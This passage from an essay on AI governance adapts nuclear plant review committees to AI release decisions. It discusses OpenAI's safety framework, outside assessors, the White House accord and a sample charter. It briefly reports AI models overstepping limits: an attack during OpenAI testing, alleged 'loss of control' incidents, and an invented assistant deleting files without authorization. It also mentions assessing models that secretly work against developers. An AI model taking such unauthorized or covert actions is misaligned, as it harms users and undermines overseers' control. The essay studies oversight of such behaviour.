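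This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a product, but the public doesn't know which one did. The advisory group may have recommended against release, or executives may have decided for themselves after a summer of embarrassing incidents. The difference will matter when a model has similar faults but the company is under less scrutiny.

OpenAI has since argued for a stricter procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28. Developers would have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become "safety cases", which are organized arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that the documents could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

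The November post divides model development and use into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A model deployed internally can gain access to employees' messages, the company's code and its computing systems, so the review before internal deployment may be as important as the one before public release. For Astra, OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended and which it must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use.

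OpenAI is less definite about who conducts these reviews. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing every deployment in scope. The new wording might only reflect the larger number of decisions, many of them too small for a committee of leaders. But it could also allow an important decision to skip the group, so the revised framework should specify which decisions the group must review. OpenAI's leadership can adopt that revision on its own authority, after a recommendation from the group, whose powers the revision would define.

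### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman then pledged on September 12, 2026, that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
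| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |

Most of the details in the table come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). He welcomed the choice of organizations but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the four organizations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The closest to such a check is a second assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

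Assessors' access to employees is restricted too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

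An approved list seriously limits what a reviewer can learn. The invented offsite board learned about the postponed pump seal because its members interviewed engineers without supervisors in the room. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report, ostensibly over how they shared information with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make the remaining employees cautious with reviewers even without an approved list.

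The publication terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings it merely dislikes, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers will then at least know where the gaps are, which they could not have learned from the audit that praised the reactor head cleaning at Davis-Besse.

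### The accord and the law

The four agreements also support a commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. OpenAI has said publicly that its embedded assessments support its promise in the accord to accept independent assessment of its safety controls.

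Companies and officials set deadlines at a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for internal controls should be in place, and an independent board committee should meet to review whether the company is complying.

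The accord would give every signatory something like an auditor and an offsite board, which is an advance for companies that had neither. But the company hires its own auditor, and the board committee is assigned to review compliance with the accord, not to approve particular releases. A company that missed a date would not have broken the law, though it would face political embarrassment and perhaps an angry president.

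The binding rules mostly require developers to disclose their safety practices and follow what they publish. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act as signed does not require an outside audit, and a developer can weaken its framework without the state's approval, whereas a nuclear licensee needs the NRC's approval for a reduction in commitment.

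OpenAI covers these duties, and those under the European Union's AI Act, in a document separate from its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The company can presumably drop those extra practices more easily than those the law requires, so it matters which document contains the rules for the advisory group.

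ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that the company put growth ahead of safety. A court may reject these allegations. If the case goes far enough for the state to demand internal records, it could reveal what the advisory group recommended and who decided. Neither the accord nor the embedded assessments currently require OpenAI to publish that information.

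## Nuclear committee features adapted to AI deployment review

Comparisons of AI with nuclear technology often focus on weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many cover early atomic research, strategy between rival states or international institutions. A newer group, on domestic safety regulation, covers regulators' powers, liability, incident reporting and companies' risk management, but Hatz's summary of it does not mention plants' own review committees.

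An AI developer could set up committees like those at nuclear plants without a treaty or a new law. Eight features seem worth adapting, some based on rules the plants had and others on rules they needed but lacked.

### A written list of decisions

Peach Bottom's rules listed the kinds of change that the onsite committee had to review before the plant acted. An AI developer's list should go well beyond public releases. It could include:

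- training runs and tests in which a highly capable model can use software tools;
- the first use of a new model by the company's own staff;
- public release;
- new permissions for a model already in use, such as access to email or payments;
- the removal or weakening of a safeguard.

With such a list, reviewers would have looked at the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, even though OpenAI was not releasing anything. A list also stops executives from consulting reviewers only when it suits them. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members then resigned (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*).

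Someone still has to decide whether a change belongs on the list. Davis-Besse's staff never did a safety evaluation for the clogged air coolers, so the onsite committee had no evaluation to review. An AI committee could guard against this by checking a random sample of the items staff excluded. If one in 20 excluded items should have been on the list, a sample of 20 a month has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one mistake. Over three months, the chance is about 95 percent.

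The main drawback is the time reviewers spend reading. A developer that updates its software every day could have even more changes to screen than a nuclear plant, so the committee should read the few large packages in full and leave the rest to trained individual reviewers, as Duke Power did.

### A quorum that limits line managers

The managers who build and sell models are an AI developer's nearest equivalent of line management, and they should be a minority at any meeting that reviews a release. Otherwise the people who most need a product to ship could approve it among themselves. Peach Bottom's rules allowed something similar, since the superintendent and four of his subordinates were enough for a quorum. The limit has to apply to attendance as well as membership, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's template for offsite boards omits the attendance limit.

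Schuett and colleagues warn that if a board's quorum is too high, it may be unable to adopt decisions, which could bias it toward inaction. For a release committee, the effect of inaction depends on whether the company needs the committee's recommendation to release a model. If it does, absent members delay the product. If executives can go ahead without one, as OpenAI's can, the model can be released without review. Delay is the safer default, and the company can limit delays by naming alternates in advance. The head of the product should not choose the alternates.

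### Written notice when an executive overrules the committee

Chief executives usually make the final decision on a major release, and only the directors are above them. If the chief executive rejects the committee's advice, the directors should receive the reasons in writing before the release.

At Peach Bottom the committee had to write the notice, but at an AI developer the chief executive would be a better choice. Peach Bottom's rules did not include a hold, but one of two or three days would give directors time to ask questions. It would cause little delay overall because it would apply only to disputed releases.

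The legal risk could be greater, since a court might later order the company to hand over the notice. Lawyers may advise executives to write as little as possible, or managers may press the committee not to object. Individual members should therefore be able to send dissents upward without winning a vote. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities), also calls for formal ways to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

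### Outside members

Outsiders give an offsite board a fresh view, and they could do the same for an AI developer. A few could sit on the internal committee, but they would probably be more useful on a separate board that reviews the committee's work.

Choosing members badly can end an outside board. Google closed its outside AI advisory council one week after announcing it, following strong opposition to some members. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content, has a sturdier structure. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust pays for the board, whose annual budget was $20 million. According to Schuett and colleagues, it was the only AI ethics board with binding decisions as of 2023. But a wrong decision about a post is much easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model.

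Paying members through a trust makes it harder for the company to threaten them financially, but who appoints and removes them probably matters more, as the contrast between PG&E's consultants and the state committee at Diablo Canyon suggests. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company not be able to remove members for their substantive decisions.

The nuclear industry also has outsiders check a plant before it first starts. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses whether a new unit is ready to start and run safely, under WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). AI developers could set up a similar body and lend it staff. But they compete more directly than most utilities do, and few would want a rival's engineers reading their test records. They would more readily accept retired employees,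 academics and nonprofit researchers as reviewers.

### A full-time investigating group

An AI developer's version of the independent safety engineering group could read incident reports from other companies, compare written procedures with what staff do, and follow up on small recurring faults. Its members wouldn't all have to be famous researchers. An NRC review plan for such a group called for an engineering degree and two to four years of experience in the member's field.

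The closest published proposal, Schuett's (2023) *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses a model common in finance that divides responsibility for risk into three "lines". Teams that provide the product manage its risks, specialists support and challenge those teams, and auditors who are independent of senior management report to the board of directors. In this model, a release committee would probably belong with the specialists, and the auditors would check whether it worked.

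Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three levels at which auditors could work.

| Level | What auditors would check | How soon the results go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards work under attack | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | Less quickly | Medium |
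| Governance | Release decisions, escalation and overrides | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits look like the best place to start. An auditor could list every release from the past year, check which ones went to the committee, and confirm that the directors were told of each override. These checks require no special knowledge of AI, but they would not show whether the committee's advice was good, so the company would still need investigators who understand the models.

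Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can gain control of it, and that its value depends on how able the individual auditors are. The nuclear cases support all three points. Davis-Besse's safety engineers agreed to a delay they seemed uneasy about, even though they no longer reported to engineering. A developer that assigns four good engineers to investigation also has four fewer to build safeguards.

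### Direct access to raw evidence

Reviewers should be able to read complete test records, ask for new tests and use the model themselves. Auditors at Davis-Besse praised the cleaning of the reactor head based on a written report, without watching the videos of the head. The NRC's resident inspectors and their branch chief had not watched the videos either, according to working notes in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002).

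Access isn't enough if reviewers don't recognize a problem when they see it. During the 2000 outage, the resident inspector saw a picture, reproduced by GAO, of rust and boric acid on the reactor vessel head, but he did not follow it up. Members of an AI committee would need some practice reading test records before judging a real release.

There may also be far more records than people can read, and a company will be tempted to have another AI model summarize them. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) argues that reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming their own view can start to treat the absence of a flag from the system as evidence that nothing is wrong. A simple precaution is to have each member read a random sample of records before the summary.

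Wide access increases the risk of leaks, and test records can contain working cyberattacks or details of how a model works. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving reviewers different levels of access, setting time limits, and keeping the most sensitive material in a secure "clean room".

### A reporting line above the product organization

The outside board and the investigators should report to the directors, preferably to a committee of directors who are not employees. Peach Bottom's owner set up this kind of reporting only after its top executives had responded poorly to more than two years of warnings. Schuett and colleagues note that directors often work part-time and depend on management for information, so they need an independent source inside the company. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI must already report assessments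 of their risk management to their board or a similar body, according to Gomez and colleagues.

However, directors may be too far removed from the work to judge a dispute about test methods, and some own shares that would rise after a successful launch. The investigators should send their findings to the directors and the responsible managers at the same time, so that routine problems don't have to wait for a directors' meeting.

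### Rules the company cannot weaken alone

No US agency can refuse an AI developer's reduction in commitment the way the NRC can refuse a nuclear plant's, so a company would have to give that power to somebody else. It could require the outside board's consent to such reductions or sign a contract with a separate organization. Schuett and colleagues point out that a contract can make an external board's decisions legally binding, although the company would face at most contractual liability.

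This would prevent a company from dropping its quorum or hold rule when the rule becomes inconvenient. But it would also make minor changes harder. Duquesne Light waited a year for an amendment that included a new job title, so an AI company should be free to change titles and strengthen rules without anyone's approval.

### An illustrative charter

The terms below are an illustration, not any company's actual rules. "Product staff" means the people who build or sell the models.

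| | Internal committee | Outside board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine, including four product staff; the chair is not one of them | Seven: five outsiders and two employees who are not product staff |
| Who appoints them | The chief executive, with the outside board's consent | Directors who are not employees, for one fixed term of four years |
| Quorum | Six, with product staff fewer than half of those present | Five |
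| Work | Reviews every item on the written list in advance, and 20 excluded items a month | Meets every quarter, and whenever the chief executive overrules the committee |
| Evidence | Full test records three working days before the meeting | The same records, and four full-time investigators who report to the board |
| Vote | Majority of those present; a tie is a recommendation against | Majority of those present |
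| Power | Recommends | Can extend a hold once, by up to 14 days |

Four further rules apply:

1. If the chief executive rejects the committee's recommendation, the outside board and the directors must receive written reasons within 24 hours. The company cannot go ahead until 72 hours after they receive them. The hold never applies to a step that stops or restricts a model.
2. Any committee member can send a dissent to the outside board.
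3. Management must answer each of the outside board's findings in writing within 30 days.
4. The company can strengthen these rules at any time. To weaken them, it needs the outside board's consent and must give 30 days' public notice.

The power to extend a hold goes further than anything in the Nuclear Energy Institute's rules for offsite boards. A nuclear board needs this power less because the NRC can order a plant to shut down. The directors keep the final say under the charter, but they can end an extension early only if the share of directors voting to end it is at least as large as the share of the board that voted for it. This rule adapts an option that Schuett and colleagues describe for overriding an ethics board.

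### One release under the charter

In this invented example, a company wants to release an assistant that can work on a customer's computer for hours at a time. The product team has tested it on 2,000 tasks, and in six of them it did something the user had not authorized, such as deleting files. That rate of 0.3 percent is below the company's limit of 0.5 percent.

The committee meets at 10 a.m. on Monday, the day before the company hopes to release the assistant. Seven members attend, three of them product staff. A member from the security team has read the full records and noticed that only 100 of the 2,000 tasks took more than an hour. Five of the six failures were in that group, so the failure rate on long tasks was 5 percent. The company expects customers to run about 10,000 long tasks a day. At that rate, the assistant would take around 500 unauthorized actions daily. Because the sample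 includes only 100 long tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 2 percent to about 11 percent.

The three product staff vote for a full release. The other four vote to limit tasks to one hour until the company has run more tests, so the committee recommends the limit. If a fourth product manager had replaced one of those four, the vote might have gone the other way, but the meeting would not have had a quorum.

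| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 4 p.m. | The chief executive decides on a full release because a competitor is about to launch a similar product |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | The outside board and the directors receive the written reasons, and the 72-hour hold begins |
| Wednesday | Six members of the outside board meet and vote 4 to 2 to extend the hold by seven days |
| Thursday | Four of the nine directors vote to end the extension, but they need six |
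| Thursday of the next week, 6 p.m. | The hold ends |

During the extension, the investigators run another 400 long tasks and find 18 failures. The combined rate is 23 in 500, or 4.6 percent. The chief executive accepts the one-hour limit, and the company releases the assistant on Friday, ten days late.

The charter didn't give anyone a permanent veto. After the hold ended, the chief executive could still have released the full version, but the directors would have known about the 4.6 percent. If the retest had found only one failure in 400, the company would have lost ten days and perhaps some customers over a false alarm. Some delays of this kind are unavoidable if the board is to stop any bad releases.

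### Speed, secrecy and the missing regulator

AI models change much faster than nuclear plants, and developers could object to review for that reason. Gomez and colleagues, citing figures from 2024, put the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and it may be shorter now. A board that meets every quarter could easily miss a release. But the internal committee can meet whenever it needs to, and the outside board has to act quickly only when there is a dispute. The rules for quorums and notices also don't have to change with each model. Frequent releases are therefore a better reason to keep reports short than to forgo review.

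The objection that AI has no agreed safety analysis is harder to answer. A release committee has nothing like the safety analysis report on which a 50.59 evaluation depends. Published proposals would fill the gap with safety cases, the organized arguments that OpenAI has also suggested. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would require developers to make such a case before each new stage of development. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the method can carry over from nuclear power, which it treats as the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines.

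A written case would help, because the committee could at least test its assumptions. In the invented release, the product team would have had to claim that its 2,000 tasks resembled what customers would do, and someone could have challenged that claim. But the people who write the case usually want the release, and a document can satisfy a procedure without anyone facing the problem. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's system of nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima accident encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while formally complying with procedures. Until AI has better methods, committees will have to rely more on their members' judgment, which makes the members' independence more important.

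The lack of a regulator is also a weakness. Davis-Besse's managers had to take the 20 outside assessments after 2004 seriously because they needed to satisfy the NRC. An AI company that ignored its charter would face angry directors, resignations or perhaps a lawsuit. California can enforce a developer's published framework, so including the charter in it would give the charter some legal force. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that Congress give an expert board the authority to approve or reject key decisions. That would be much stronger, but the proposal is for one central project, not several competing companies.

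Qualified outsiders are scarce, and many hold shares in AI companies, consult for them or hope to work for them. Nuclear boards have a similar problem, since they draw many members from their own industry, but nuclear power has a large supply of retired executives, which AI is too young to have. A developer could require members to disclose their financial interests and bar anyone who has shares in the company or a direct competitor. It could also fill some seats with people who know about computer security or accident investigation. These members would need help with the technical details, but they could ask who had checked a claim and how.

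Companies will object to much of this on grounds of secrecy, and the objection is sound for the most sensitive records, which two or three members could read in a secure room. The directors can still receive a vote count and a page of reasons that leaves out dangerous technical details, such as how to build a cyberweapon. If the company and the board disagree about what should stay confidential, they could use an arbitrator, as PG&E and the state committee at Diablo Canyon do.

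### The sceptics' best case

Much of the published criticism of the nuclear comparison concerns international control. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) responds to calls for an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the comparison because AI has uses throughout the economy, doesn't depend on a scarce material like enriched uranium, and gains strategic value gradually, not all at once as with a first bomb. The last two reasons have no bearing on whether a chief executive should have to explain in writing a decision to override the review committee.

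A sceptic could argue that nuclear committees are a poor model for AI review because reactors are much better understood. A power reactor has one main job. Its engineers understand the physics, can list most of the accidents that matter, and share decades of records with people who run similar plants. In the invented valve example at Peach Bottom, the reactor engineer asked when the 20 seconds began, and somebody could look up the answer. An AI model has to respond to whatever millions of users ask, and even its developers can't explain much of its behavior, so nobody on a release committee can know it as well as a maintenance engineer knows a pump.

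On this view, the committee would mainly add delay and an appearance of rigor. Its approval might even do harm by making customers and officials less careful. The sceptic could add that nuclear reviewers missed serious faults at Millstone and Davis-Besse, even though they were reviewing well-understood machines and had a regulator's support. A developer might prevent more harm by spending the money on better tests and on monitors that can shut a model down.

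The sceptics are largely right about the technical side, because a committee can't yet check an AI model against a detailed account of how it is supposed to work. Borrowing the forms of a 50.59 evaluation would not change that. But many failures at nuclear plants had little to do with physics. Managers had schedules to keep, subordinates worried about their careers, and reviewers trusted summaries. AI companies have the same problems. In the invented release, nobody had to understand the model's inner workings to see that five of the six failures came from long tasks.

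Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even if it isn't close, partly because it shows what not to do. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* similarly argues that history offers lessons but not blueprints. These are fair reasons to study the committees, but they don't address the worry about false reassurance.

A company could test for that by giving the committee planted faults to find. A nuclear plant could do the same, but it would be harder because the plant would have to make sure that mechanics didn't install the wrong valve as a result. If the committee missed most of the faults, the sceptics would be right about that committee, and the company should change it or spend the money on something else.
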